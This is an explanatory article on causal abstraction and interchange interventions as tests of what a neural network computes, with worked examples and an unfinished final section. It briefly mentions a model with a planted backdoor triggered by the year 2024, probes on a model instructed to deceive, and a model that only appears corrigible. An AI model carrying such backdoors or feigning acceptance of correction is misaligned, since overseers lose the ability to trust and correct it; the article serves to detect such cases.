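# Causal abstraction and interchange interventions as a standard for claims about what a neural network computes

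## Why does finding information in a network not show that the network uses it?

Causal abstraction is a formal account of when a neural network implements a simpler algorithm with named variables. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which studies the inner workings of neural networks to explain their behaviour. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical weights. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets these weights by adjusting them until the outputs on example data improve. A language model is a neural network that continues text. Researchers can read every number inside such a model, but the numbers have no labels. A statement that the model "represents" truth or "computes" a sum is therefore a hypothesis, and causal abstraction is one proposed way to test it.

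Suppose developers have trained a language model to accept correction, and it agrees and cooperates when told that they plan to retrain it or shut it down. Safety researchers call this trait corrigibility. *OPIUM* (2026), a study of methods for pushing models towards such traits, defines it as willingness to let an outside operator correct, modify or shut down the system. A researcher then finds a pattern in the model's inner layers that correlates with acceptance, and concludes that the model values oversight. That conclusion is about what causes the behaviour, and so about whether the behaviour would persist in situations that the training did not cover. But a model that agrees to almost any polite proposal would give the same answers to the familiar questions.

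### Activations and directions

A language model processes text in layers. For each word or piece of a word, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, which later layers take as input. This list is a vector, and a vector with d entries is a point in d-dimensional space. In GPT-2-XL, an older language model, d is 1,600.

A direction in this space is a fixed vector φ, usually of length one. The projection φᵀh measures how far an activation h lies along φ and is calculated by multiplying their matching entries and adding the products. If h = (3, 1) and φ = (0.6, 0.8), the projection is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. Several directions together span a subspace, as two directions span a plane. A single direction spans a one-dimensional subspace.

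A single neuron, one entry of the activation vector, often responds to several unrelated things, so interpretability researchers look for concepts along directions instead. The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks encode concepts as directions in the space of activations. In an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), inputs about different cats produce activations that lie far along directions such as "furriness" and "pointy-earedness", so these activations are close together. The weak version of the hypothesis is that at least some concepts are encoded this way. The strong version is that all or nearly all are, so that an activation is roughly a weighted sum of concept directions, h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …, where each weight α is the strength of one concept.

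In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) find good support for the weak version of the linear representation hypothesis and substantial evidence against the strong version, including concepts that spread over several interacting subspaces. They treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) questions whether the hypothesis as usually worded is falsifiable, and argues that a claim of linear representation has a definite meaning only for a given model, location, feature definition and dataset.

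*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) points out that the direction along which a network writes a concept can differ from the direction that recovers it. Suppose a network writes "cat" as (1, 0) and "happy" as (1, 1). A happy cat is then (2, 1). Projecting onto (1, 0) yields 2, which mixes the two concepts. Projecting onto (1, −1) yields 1 for a happy cat and 0 for anything happy that is not a cat, so (1, −1) detects cats perfectly although the network never writes along it.

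### What a probe can establish

A probe is a small model that predicts a property of the input from a network's activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes how a researcher runs the network on labelled inputs, records the activations at some layer, and trains a classifier to predict the labels from them. Training the probe does not change the network. A linear probe computes ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the activation, W and b are learned during training, and g turns the result into a prediction. For a yes-or-no property, W amounts to a single direction, and the probe checks which side of a threshold the activation falls on along that direction. To build a probe for acceptance of correction, a researcher would label conversations by whether the model accepts or resists correction, train the probe on some of them, and measure its accuracy on the rest.

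High probe accuracy means that the label can be decoded from the activations. Even this conclusion needs controls, because a flexible probe can memorise its training examples. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed training the same probe on random labels and subtracting that accuracy from its accuracy on the real labels. Other researchers train probes on the activations of randomised networks, and Belinkov reports that these probes also recover a good deal of information.

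Controls of this kind do not answer Belinkov's main objection. The probe is trained separately from the network, and once the researcher has recorded the activations, the experiment no longer uses the network's output. The probe would score just as well if no later layer used the property.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, construct a small network that contains information it does not use. It takes three numbers i, j and k and returns their sum. Its middle layer has three units, which hold i + j, i + j + k, and k. The output copies the unit with the full total and gives the other two a weight of zero. For the input (1, 2, 3), the middle layer is (3, 6, 3) and the output is 6. A probe for i + j succeeds perfectly because the first unit holds that sum, but changing that unit from 3 to 100 would leave the output at 6.

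Something similar happens in networks that nobody designed to demonstrate it. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined trials on which a language model had picked the wrong answer from several candidates. A linear probe on the final layer still recovered the right answer with an accuracy of 0.739, 37 times the rate of chance. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied a vision model that counts objects. In the last layer, probes recovered the count accurately from the activations at the objects' positions, but replacing those activations no longer changed the model's answer. In the middle layers, replacing activations did change the answer even though probes recovered little from them, so a failed probe does not show that a location is irrelevant.

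Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested whether a model uses the directions that align with a probe separating true from false statements. They instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to deceive and had it answer "True" or "False". They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large set, and ranked the directions twice: by alignment with the probe, and by how strongly the model's answer responds to small changes along each direction. Only two directions appeared in the top 16 of both rankings. Removing directions that ranked high in both changed between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing directions that ranked high only for probe alignment changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. On statements not used in the ranking, the difference was smaller, with 12.2%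 of answers changed by directions high in both rankings and 8.5% by those high only for probe alignment. Probe alignment is therefore some evidence that the model uses a direction, but weak evidence.

Probes can still be useful for detection, which only requires that the information be decodable, even if the network doesn't use it. Barez and colleagues describe a detector that Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues built for a model with a planted fault. The model behaves badly when the prompt contains a trigger, such as the year 2024. The detector separated triggered from untriggered inputs almost perfectly.

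### What a steering vector can establish

A steering vector is one that a researcher adds to a network's activations during a run to push the output towards some behaviour. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) built each vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts by subtracting one prompt's activations from the other's. It then scaled the difference and added it at the same layer in later runs. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged the difference over many pairs and tested behaviours including corrigibility.

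Each pair contains the same multiple-choice question twice, once with the corrigible answer and once with the opposite answer. One question is whether the model consents to a plan to make it speak in more slang. The steering vector v is the average of h(question, corrigible answer) − h(question, opposite answer), and steering replaces h with h + αv, where α sets the strength and the sign. On 50 new questions, Llama 2 13B Chat gave the corrigible answer an average probability of 0.57. Adding the vector raised the probability to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45.

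The vector can change the model's behaviour, but it is much less clear what the vector contains. Averaging cancels what varies between questions and keeps what the corrigible answers have in common. In the slang question, the corrigible answer is also the agreeable one. If that holds across much of the dataset, a vector for general agreeableness would produce the same scores. A written instruction to be corrigible, without steering, raised the score to 0.79, nearly as much as the vector did. This shows that the model responds to such an instruction, but it doesn't show what the model computes without one.

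Steering also works unevenly. In the same experiment, adding the vector for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) slightly lowered the sycophancy score, from 0.63 to 0.60. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), which evaluated the method on 36 datasets, notes earlier findings that the effects differ greatly between behaviours and are sometimes the opposite of what was intended. *OPIUM* reports that steering either of two traits, one of them corrigibility, has strong side effects on safety, measured by how often the steered model complies with malicious requests. A vector that changes both consent to retraining and compliance with harmful requests does not isolate one variable.

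The three-number network illustrates the logical point without this noise. With k kept the same, the average middle-layer activations for inputs where i + j is 12 differ from those for inputs where it is 2 by (10, 10, 0). Adding that vector to the activations for (1, 2, 3) gives (13, 16, 3), and the output rises from 6 to 16, exactly as if i + j had grown by ten. The whole effect runs through the unit that holds the full total, and the unit in which the probe found i + j still contributes nothing.

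### Causal models and interventions

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables. *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability* (Zhang, 2024) describes the basic form of an intervention, which replaces the rule for one variable with a fixed value and leaves the other rules unchanged.

In a car, for example, the needle on the fuel gauge follows the fuel in the tank, the engine runs if there is fuel, and the car moves if the engine runs or someone pushes it. An observer who sees only the needle can predict very well whether the engine will run. But moving the needle to "full" by hand won't start a car with an empty tank, whereas draining a full tank stops the engine. Pushing the car moves it whether or not there is fuel, so it doesn't show how the car normally moves.

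In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) draw on James Woodward to summarise the philosophical view behind such experiments. One variable directly causes another if some possible intervention on the first would change the second while everything else stays fixed. In medicine or economics, such interventions are expensive or impossible. But a neural network is a causal model, with activations as variables and layers as rules, and a researcher can set any activation to any value and rerun the computation.

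### Three claims and a stricter standard

These tools distinguish three claims about the model that accepts correction. The weakest is that acceptance is decodable, meaning that a probe can recover it from the activations. The needle on the gauge meets that standard. The second is that a direction can influence the output, so that adding it makes acceptance more or less frequent, much as a push on the bumper moves the car. The strongest, which only the fuel meets in the car, is that the network computes a variable and uses it. This means that the network computes an intermediate value, such as whether a request comes from someone entitled to correct the model, and later layers use that value. Setting it to something else then produces the behaviour that belongs to the new value.

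The strongest claim also fits the philosophical criteria for representation that Millière and Buckner cite. By these criteria, an activation pattern represents a feature if it carries information about that feature, influences behaviour in a way that suits the task, and can be wrong. A variable that the network uses meets the last criterion because, if a researcher sets it to a false value, the network should act as though that value were true.

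Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, similarly match claims to evidence, using a model's refusal of harmful requests as their example. If activations at a layer predict refusal, then refusal can be decoded there, but the layer may not compute it. If changing the activations changes refusal, then the intervention works under the conditions tested, but the researcher may not have found the mechanism, and the effect may not hold against new attempts to get round it. "The model values oversight" is also a claim about mechanism, and it is meant to apply in new situations, so neither a probe nor a steering vector supports it.

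Some researchers tried to improve on probing by adding an intervention. In amnesic probing, as Barez and colleagues explain, the experimenter removes the part of the activation that lies along the probe's direction w, replacing h with h − (hᵀw / ‖w‖²)w, and checks whether the network's performance suffers. If it does, something along that direction mattered, but the removal may also have damaged other information. If performance holds up, the network may have a second copy of the information elsewhere. Deletion also doesn't test what effect each value of the supposed variable has.

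Geiger and colleagues proposed a stricter test. The researcher first writes down the algorithm that the network supposedly follows, including its intermediate variables, and specifies where the network represents each one. The researcher then performs interchange interventions, which run the network on one input while setting some of its activations to the values they take on another. For the network that adds three numbers, the hypothesis might be that it first computes i + j and then adds k. If so, each replacement value of i + j should produce a specific new total. The unit on which the probe scored perfectly fails this test, because the output stays the same when a replacement changes i + j.

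## How does an interchange intervention test a claim about a network?

An interchange intervention runs a network on a base input but replaces some of its activations with those from a run on a source input. To test the hypothesis that a network computes i + j before adding k, Geiger and colleagues use (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 6) as the source. In the algorithm, changing i + j from its base value of 3 to its source value of 9, while keeping the base value of k, gives 9 + 3 = 12. A network that follows the algorithm should therefore return 12 when the activations hypothesized to represent i + j are replaced with those from the source run. Without the intervention, it should return 6 for the base input and 15 for the source input.

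In the hand-built network whose output copies the full total, the other two units also fail this test, like the unit that holds i + j. Swapping the unit that holds k leaves the output at 6. Swapping the unit that holds the full total gives 15, because that unit's value includes the source's k as well as its i + j.

### The procedure

The researcher first writes the hypothesis as an algorithm with at least one intermediate variable. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest case with two rules, v = f(x) and y = g(x, v). Here f computes the intermediate variable v from the input x, and g computes the output y from x and v. In one of the paper's examples, a language model adds two-digit numbers, and v records whether the last digits sum to more than 9, in which case the algorithm carries a one.

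Next, the researcher matches v to a part of the network, such as a group of units in one layer. This match is called an alignment. The researcher must also specify how the network's inputs and outputs correspond to the algorithm's, for example that an output above zero counts as "true". v needs no such translation in advance. If v is true on a source input, whatever activation the aligned part has on that input counts as "true". Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that the alignment fails if the aligned part has the same activation on two inputs for which the algorithm gives v different values.

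The swap takes two runs of the network. The researcher first runs it on the source input and records the activation of the aligned part. Then the researcher runs it on the base input, overwrites the aligned part with the recorded activation, and lets the later layers compute as usual. The researcher makes the same swap in the algorithm, so its output is g applied to the base input and the source's value of v. Finally, the researcher compares the network's output with the algorithm's.

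For the carrying example, let the base be 27 + 64, which carries a one, and the source be 18 + 11, which does not. Without an intervention, the answers are 91 and 29. With the base's carry set to zero, as in the source, the tens digits give 2 + 6 = 8 and the last digit is still 1, so the algorithm predicts 81.

If an algorithm has several intermediate variables, each can be replaced at the same time with its value from a different source. *Causal Abstraction* contains an example in which the input is two pairs of shapes, and the output is true if both pairs match or neither does. The algorithm has one intermediate variable for each pair, which records whether the pair matches. Suppose the base is (triangle, triangle, triangle, square) and the source is (square, triangle, triangle, triangle). Exactly one pair matches in each, so both outputs are "false". Replacing either variable in the base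 with its value from the source makes the two variables equal, so the predicted output is "true".

With three possible shapes, there are 3⁴ = 81 inputs. Swapping one variable allows 81² = 6,561 combinations of base and source, and swapping both variables from separate sources allows 81³ = 531,441. Geiger and colleagues set the weights of a small network by hand to follow this algorithm, and confirmed with a program that the network and the algorithm agree on every swap. Real tasks have too many inputs for a complete check. In their 2021 study of a language model, they sampled 1,000 inputs, which already give a million ordered pairs.

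Many researchers call interchange interventions "activation patching." Some use that term more broadly to include ablations, which replace activations with zeros or averages rather than with activations from a source input.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

A network that has learned a complicated task will rarely match a simple algorithm on every swap, so researchers report the share of swaps that agree. This share is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, define it as an average over all combinations of inputs. For one source and one variable, the formula is

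IIA = (1 / |X|²) × Σ_b Σ_s 1[ N(b; H ← H(s)) = A(b; V ← V(s)) ]

X is the set of inputs, |X| is its size, b is the base and s is the source. N(b; H ← H(s)) is the network's output on b, translated into the algorithm's terms, when the aligned part H is set to the activation it has on s. A(b; V ← V(s)) is the algorithm's output on b when the variable V is set to the value it has on s. The bracket 1[…] equals 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise. With k sources, the sum runs over k + 1 inputs and the divisor becomes |X|ᵏ⁺¹.

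*Causal Abstraction* defines IIA more generally as the expected rate of agreement under a probability distribution over interventions, which the researcher chooses. An IIA therefore has a definite meaning only when the set of pairs and the weight of each are specified.

### An example with sixteen pairs

Geiger and colleagues construct a network small enough to check by hand. It computes the logical "and" (conjunction) of two inputs x₁ and x₂, each of which is 0 for false or 1 for true. The hidden layer has two units, and its weights rotate the input by 20 degrees:

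h₁ = cos(20°) x₁ − sin(20°) x₂ ≈ 0.940 x₁ − 0.342 x₂

h₂ = sin(20°) x₁ + cos(20°) x₂ ≈ 0.342 x₁ + 0.940 x₂

The output is o = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8, and the network's answer is "true" when o is above zero. It answers all four inputs correctly:

| Input | h₁ | h₂ | o | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0,0] | 0.00 | 0.00 | −1.80 | false |
| [0,1] | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | false |
| [1,0] | 0.94 | 0.34 | −0.52 | false |
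| [1,1] | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | true |

The algorithm copies the first input into a variable V₁ and the second into a variable V₂, and returns "true" if both are true. Suppose the researcher aligns V₁ with the first hidden unit, H₁. A swap then takes h₁ from the source and h₂ from the base, so the output is o = h₁(s) + h₂(b) − 1.8. The algorithm predicts "true" exactly when the source's first input and the base's second input are both 1. The next table lists the network's output for all 16 pairs, each followed by the algorithm's prediction (T or F).

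| Base | Source [0,0] | Source [0,1] | Source [1,0] | Source [1,1] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0,0] | −1.80, F | −2.14, F | −0.86, F | −1.20, F |
| [0,1] | −0.86, F | −1.20, F | 0.08, T | **−0.26, T** |
| [1,0] | −1.46, F | −1.80, F | −0.52, F | −0.86, F |
| [1,1] | −0.52, F | −0.86, F | 0.42, T | 0.08, T |

The sign of the output matches the prediction in 15 of the 16 cells, so the IIA is 15/16, or about 0.94. The exception is the base [0,1] with the source [1,1]. The swap produces the activations (0.598, 0.940). Their sum, 1.54, is below the required 1.8, so the network outputs "false" where the algorithm predicts "true".

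The failure occurs because each hidden unit depends on both inputs. On the source [1,1], the second input lowers h₁ by 0.342, and in an ordinary run the first input offsets this by raising h₂ by the same amount. The swap copies the reduction in h₁ but not the increase in h₂. Aligning V₂ with the second unit, H₂, also gives 15 out of 16. The one failure, with base [1,1] and source [0,1], produces the same pair of activations.

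The hypothesis requires agreement on every swap, so this one failure shows that H₁ does not play the role of V₁. We could not have detected this from the network's performance on its task, which was perfect.

### The same swap in rotated coordinates

The failure counts against the alignment and leaves open whether the network follows the algorithm in some other way. Because each unit mixes the two inputs, the researcher can try describing the layer in different coordinates. Rotating the activations by −20 degrees gives

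y₁ = 0.940 h₁ + 0.342 h₂

y₂ = −0.342 h₁ + 0.940 h₂

This rotation undoes the rotation in the weights, so y₁ equals x₁ and y₂ equals x₂. The researcher now aligns V₁ with the coordinate y₁. To make a swap, they rotate the base and source activations, replace the base's y₁ with the source's, rotate the result back, and continue the run. Geiger and colleagues call this a distributed interchange intervention because a single coordinate can be spread over many units.

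For the pair that failed before, the rotation turns the base activations (−0.342, 0.940) into (0, 1) and the source activations (0.598, 1.282) into (1, 1). Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (1, 1). Rotating back gives (0.598, 1.282), and the output is 0.08, which counts as "true" and agrees with the algorithm.

Swapping y₁ always gives the layer the activations it would have for an input with the source's first value and the base's second value. The network's output is correct for all four inputs, so it returns the conjunction of those two values, as the algorithm predicts. The network and the algorithm therefore agree on all 16 pairs, and the IIA is 1. Here the right rotation follows from the known weights. For a trained network, a researcher has to search for it, usually by distributed alignment search, which learns the rotation from examples.

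### How a wrong alignment can score high

An IIA of 0.94 is less impressive than it looks, because even a unit that carries no information about the input can score well above zero. Suppose the hidden layer had an extra unit with the same activation on every input. Swapping that unit's activation changes nothing, so the network gives its ordinary answer to the base input. That answer matches the algorithm's output on 12 of the 16 pairs, for an IIA of 0.75, because in those pairs the new value of V₁ doesn't change the algorithm's output either.

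In their 2021 study, Geiger and colleagues call a pair impactful if the swap changes the algorithm's output on the base input. Only four of the 16 pairs here are impactful: the base [0,1] with the sources [1,0] and [1,1], and the base [1,1] with the sources [0,0] and [0,1]. Scoring them separately from the other 12 gives a clearer view of five possible alignments for V₁:

| Part of the network aligned with V₁ | All 16 pairs | 4 impactful pairs | Other 12 pairs |
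|---|---|---|---|
| A unit that never varies | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| H₂ | 11 | 2 | 9 |
| H₁ and H₂ together | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| H₁ | 15 | 3 | 12 |
| The rotated coordinate y₁ | 16 | 4 | 12 |

The constant unit fails on every impactful pair, so these pairs alone are enough to rule it out. But they are a poor test of whether a location contains too much. Swapping both hidden units replaces the entire layer, so the network gives the output it would normally give for the source. This scores 3 out of 4 on the impactful pairs, the same as H₁. The scores differ only on the other 12 pairs. With the base [1,1] and the source [1,0], for instance, V₁ is true in both, so the output should stay "true", but replacing the whole layer also brings in the source's second input and changes the output to "false".

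Pairs whose predicted output differs from the ordinary outputs of both inputs are especially informative, because a location that holds no information about the input, or all of it, cannot produce that output. The carrying example is such a pair, since 81 is the answer to neither sum. So is the base [0,1] with the source [1,0], where both ordinary answers are "false" and the prediction is "true". Yet H₁ passes on this pair and fails only with the base [0,1] and the source [1,1]. Without [1,1] as a source, H₁ would pass on all 12 remaining pairs and appear to be a perfect match.

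At the other extreme, a researcher could use each input as its own source. Each swap then replaces an activation with itself, so IIA equals ordinary accuracy on the task, as *Causal Abstraction* notes. The conjunction network would score 1 under any alignment.

The same consideration applies to the hypothesis that a language model checks whether a request comes from someone entitled to correct it. If the model accepts nearly every request in the test set, and the algorithm predicts acceptance for nearly every swap, even an irrelevant location will score close to 1. The test set needs pairs in which the source of the request determines the answer, and pairs in which other details differ but the answer should stay the same.

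An average, such as an IIA of 0.94, also doesn't show where the algorithm stops applying. In 2021, Geiger and colleagues therefore looked for the largest set of inputs on which every swap agrees, whichever input of a pair is the base. For H₁ this set contains three of the four inputs, since [0,1] and [1,1] can't both belong to it. A claim restricted to this set holds without exception.

### Comparison with probes and steering vectors

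A probe tests whether part of the network varies with the input as the rule v = f(x) requires, but it ignores what the later layers do. Steering tests whether pushing the activations along a direction changes the output as the rule y = g(x, v) requires, but the researcher chooses the size of the push, and no input has to produce the resulting activations. An interchange intervention tests both rules in the same run. The replacement activation comes from an actual input, so for the claim to pass, that activation has to reflect f and the output after the swap has to follow g.

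In the conjunction network, H₁ would look like V₁ to a researcher who used only a probe and a steering vector. H₁'s activation is 0 or −0.34 when the first input is false, and 0.94 or 0.60 when the first input is true. A probe that reads H₁ with a threshold of 0.3 therefore classifies the first input correctly in every case.

Steering along H₁ can also produce the predicted answer, but it doesn't distinguish H₁ from H₂. On the input [0,1], adding 1.68 raises h₁ from −0.34 to 1.34 and the output from −1.20 to 0.48, so the answer changes to "true", as it would if V₁ were true. Adding 1.68 to H₂ has the same effect on the output, which gives both units equal weight. A larger change, adding 2 to h₁ on the input [0,0], makes the output 0.2, which counts as "true", although the algorithm gives "false" for any value of V₁ when the second input is false. The interchange intervention distinguishes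 H₁ from H₂ and also reveals the pair on which H₁ fails.

According to Geiger and colleagues, a successful interchange analysis implies control of the output, but the converse does not hold. A steering vector can move activations to values that no input produces. It can even act on a part of the network that has the same activation for every input. If the constant unit in the example fed into the output, adding a large number to it would turn every answer to "true". Swapping its activation would still do nothing, because the base and source inputs give it the same value. The unit could therefore be used to control the output, even though it can't store a fact about the input.

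Geiger and colleagues compared probes with interchange interventions as ways to test whether BERT, an older language model, follows a particular algorithm. They had trained BERT to judge how two sentences are logically related. The algorithm works out the relation between matching phrases and combines these relations into a judgement about the sentences. For the phrases that form the object of each sentence, probes recovered the relation at nearly every location they examined, even after correcting for a control task with random labels. Interchange interventions succeeded at only a few locations. The best was in the fourth layer, at the position of the adjective in the first sentence's object, and even there BERT agreed with the algorithm on only a subset of the examples.

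Testing both rules together still doesn't fully test the mechanism. Sutter and colleagues argue that agreement under interchange interventions is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful account of the network. A swap in suitably chosen coordinates can connect a direction that distinguishes the inputs to another that steers the output, even when the network's own computation never connects them.

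## What must hold for a network to implement an algorithm?

An interchange experiment counts how often the network and the algorithm agree on a sample of swaps. It tests the broader hypothesis that the algorithm is an accurate simplified description of the network, even when someone intervenes on the network's inner parts. The theory of causal abstraction defines this relation for causal models in general. Geiger and colleagues note that researchers have also used the theory to study weather patterns, epidemics and human brains.

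### The central condition

*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) works through an example that goes back to Rubenstein and colleagues, who introduced the basic definition in 2017. Ninety-nine people vote on a petition after seeing a campaign's advertisements, and the petition passes if more than 49 vote yes. A detailed model has one variable for each vote and one for the total. A simpler model splits the voters into three groups of 33, with one variable for each group's number of yes votes and one for whether the petition passes.

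Suppose the groups contain 10, 15 and 18 yes votes. The total is 43, so the petition fails. A researcher then intervenes on the detailed model by fixing the votes in the first group so that 20 are yes. The total becomes 53 and the petition passes. The matching intervention on the simpler model sets the first count to 20, which gives 20 + 15 + 18 = 53, so the petition also passes there.

The two models agree whichever 20 people the researcher picks, because votes affect the result only through the total and no voter influences another. If someone in the second group copied a particular voter in the first, the second count would depend on which 20 people voted yes. The simpler model could not reproduce that dependence, so it would no longer be an abstraction of the detailed one.

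To write the condition in symbols, let L be the detailed model, H the simpler one and i an intervention on L. L_i stands for the values of all variables in L after the intervention. One function, τ, translates values of L into values of H, and another, ω, translates interventions. H is an abstraction of L if, for every intervention i that ω translates,

τ(L_i) = H_ω(i)

On the left, the researcher intervenes on the detailed model and then translates the result. On the right, they translate the intervention first and then perform it on the simpler model. Both must give the same values. Some interventions, such as fixing a single person's vote, have no translation, because that affects the group's count without setting it.

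When researchers apply the theory to interpretability, L is the network and H is the algorithm.

### From τ-abstraction to distributed abstraction

Rubenstein and colleagues called this relation an exact transformation. It can be very weak, because the researcher decides which interventions to include. If the interventions only set the input, any algorithm with the same outputs as the network qualifies, even if their intermediate steps differ. LIME, a popular method that explains a network by fitting a simple model to its outputs near one input, also compares only outputs. Geiger and colleagues note that it gives the same explanation for two networks that behave alike but work differently inside.

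Beckers and Halpern tightened the definition in 2019. In a τ-abstraction, the researcher no longer chooses which interventions to pair, because the map τ from states of L to states of H determines the pairs. An intervention on L matches one on H if τ maps the states compatible with the L intervention to exactly the states compatible with the H intervention. For example, an intervention that fixes the first group's votes with 20 in favour can only match the one that sets the first count to 20.

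Strong abstraction also requires every possible intervention on H to have a counterpart in L, including awkward ones such as setting one group's count to 0 and another's to 33.

Constructive abstraction also requires each variable of H to have its own group of variables in L. The groups cannot overlap, but the researcher may leave some variables of L out of them. In a network, each group is a set of neurons. Geiger and colleagues show that any such alignment amounts to three operations: dropping the neurons that match no variable of H, merging each remaining group into one variable, and merging values that correspond to the same value in H.

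Geiger and colleagues illustrate the operations with a network that returns the larger of two positive numbers, x₁ and x₂. It has three hidden units. y₁ is x₁ − x₂ if that is positive and 0 otherwise, y₂ is x₂ − x₁ under the same rule, and y₃ is x₁ + x₂. The output is half their sum. For the input (5, 1), the hidden layer is (4, 0, 6) and the output is 5. They drop y₃, merge y₁ and y₂ into one variable, and then merge that variable's values into two, one for when x₁ is at least as large as x₂ and one for when it is smaller. The resulting algorithm checks which number is larger and returns it.

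This algorithm is right for every input, but the last merge breaks the condition when we intervene on the merged variable. Take (5, 1) as the base and (4, 1) as the source. The first number is larger in both, so the algorithm still returns 5 after the swap. In the network, the swap replaces (4, 0) with (3, 0), and the output becomes ½ × (3 + 0 + 6) = 4.5, because the two units hold the distance between the numbers and the output depends on it. A different algorithm computes the distance D = |x₁ − x₂| and returns (x₁ + x₂ + D) / 2. After the same swap, it returns 4.5, like the network, and if D corresponds to y₁ + y₂, it meets the condition for all values of the two units. The two algorithms give the same answer for every input when there is no intervention, but the network implements only the second.

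Distributed abstraction relaxes the requirement of separate neurons. The researcher applies an alignment map, an invertible function such as a rotation that re-describes the activations, then looks for a constructive abstraction in the new coordinates. The conjunction network of the previous section matches its algorithm only after a rotation. Lorenz and Tull show that the result is still a strong abstraction, so every intervention on the algorithm must still have a counterpart in the network. But the definition provably becomes trivial if any invertible function is allowed, so a researcher who claims distributed abstraction has to state which maps are allowed.

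### Interventions that transform a rule

Distributed abstraction needs a new kind of intervention. An ordinary intervention replaces the rule for a neuron with a fixed value. Suppose instead that a variable lies along a direction φ of length one, which involves many neurons, and the researcher wants to set it to c. The activation h must then become

h + (c − φᵀh)φ

This intervention sets the projection of h onto φ to c and leaves the component perpendicular to φ unchanged. The new activation therefore depends on the h that the network's own rule has just computed, so the researcher can't discard that rule.

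Earlier versions of the theory covered only interventions that replace a rule altogether. As its main technical step, the version of *Causal Abstraction* that Geiger and colleagues published in the Journal of Machine Learning Research in 2025 adds interventions that take the existing rule and return a modified one. They call these interventionals. One of their examples fixes a single digit of whatever number a rule produces. Setting the tens digit to 5 turns 4,827 into 4,857.

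Geiger and colleagues single out sets of interventionals that share two properties with ordinary interventions, because not every modification of a rule amounts to setting a variable. The order of two interventionals makes no difference if they act on different variables, and the later one overrides the earlier if they act on the same variable. Setting digits has both properties. Flipping a true-or-false value lacks the second, because flipping twice restores the original value. Adding a steering vector also lacks it, because adding the vector again moves the activation further.

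Geiger and colleagues then define the features of a network as variables that have both properties after an invertible transformation. These features include directions in activation space and variables that no rotation can isolate. They cite "onion" representations in simple recurrent networks, which may need a nonlinear map. The theory therefore doesn't depend on the linear representation hypothesis, though most experiments do.

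### What experiments leave untested

Constructive abstraction covers every value that the aligned neurons could take. An interchange experiment can't test them all, because only activations that the network produces have a counterpart in the algorithm. Experiments therefore use input-restricted interventions, which set a variable only to values that arise on some input or under another such intervention. Lorenz and Tull call the corresponding relation "interchange abstraction" and show that it is constructive abstraction limited to these values.

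The limit can hide a difference between two readings of a network, as it does for the network that returns the larger number. On every input, y₁ or y₂ is 0, so the larger of the two units equals their sum. A researcher could define D as either one, and every swap of the pair would confirm both readings. The two differ only at activations such as (2, 3), which no input produces and where only the sum predicts the output. This difference hardly matters for an account of how the network handles its inputs, but it would matter to someone who planned to set the units by hand.

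Experiments also check less than the definition requires, because the central condition applies to all variables of the algorithm and IIA measures agreement only on the output. In a comparison of several of these tests on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, the researcher Erik concludes that even an IIA of 100% does not establish an abstraction. In his extreme case, the network's output never changes, so any algorithm with the same constant output passes, even if it contains many steps the network doesn't perform. More generally, an algorithm can pass with invented steps as long as they don't affect the output. Erik proposes locally consistent abstraction, which involves learning a translation for each variable and checking every step of the computation separately.

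Finally, the condition either holds or fails, so Geiger and colleagues also define approximate abstraction, which is a matter of degree, by a score:

S over i ~ P of Sim( τ(L_i), H_ω(i) )

Sim measures how similar the two results are, P is the probability of each intervention, and S summarises the similarities in one number. IIA is the case in which Sim is 1 if the outputs agree and 0 otherwise, and S is the average. Other choices of Sim compare the probabilities the network assigns to its answers. An earlier definition by Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern uses the largest distance over all interventions instead of an average.

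Whether researchers use the average or the worst-case score can change the verdict. If one swap in a thousand fails, the average is 0.999 but the worst-case score is 0. Geiger and colleagues suggest that safety may require a perfectly faithful account for some kinds of input and a looser one for others. If a model is said to check who is entitled to correct it, requests to shut it down might call for the stricter standard. A researcher could then require a perfect worst-case score on those requests, but testing a sample of them can only reveal failures, not rule them out.

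### A stricter definition from 2026

Lorenz and Tull restate the theory in category theory, the mathematics of how processes compose. Most of their paper shows that existing definitions are instances of one pattern, which does not change the experiments. They also add one stronger relation, mechanism-level abstraction, which requires that the network and the algorithm agree under interventions and that each rule of the algorithm match a specific piece of the network's computation.

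Whether a network meets the stricter definition depends partly on its wiring. Roughly, the neurons for one variable may affect those for a second variable only through the neurons for the second variable's direct causes in the algorithm. A researcher could check this on the network's graph without running any interchange interventions. Lorenz and Tull leave open how often typical abstractions meet the stricter definition, so for now it can supplement interchange interventions but not replace them.

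### Other methods in the same terms

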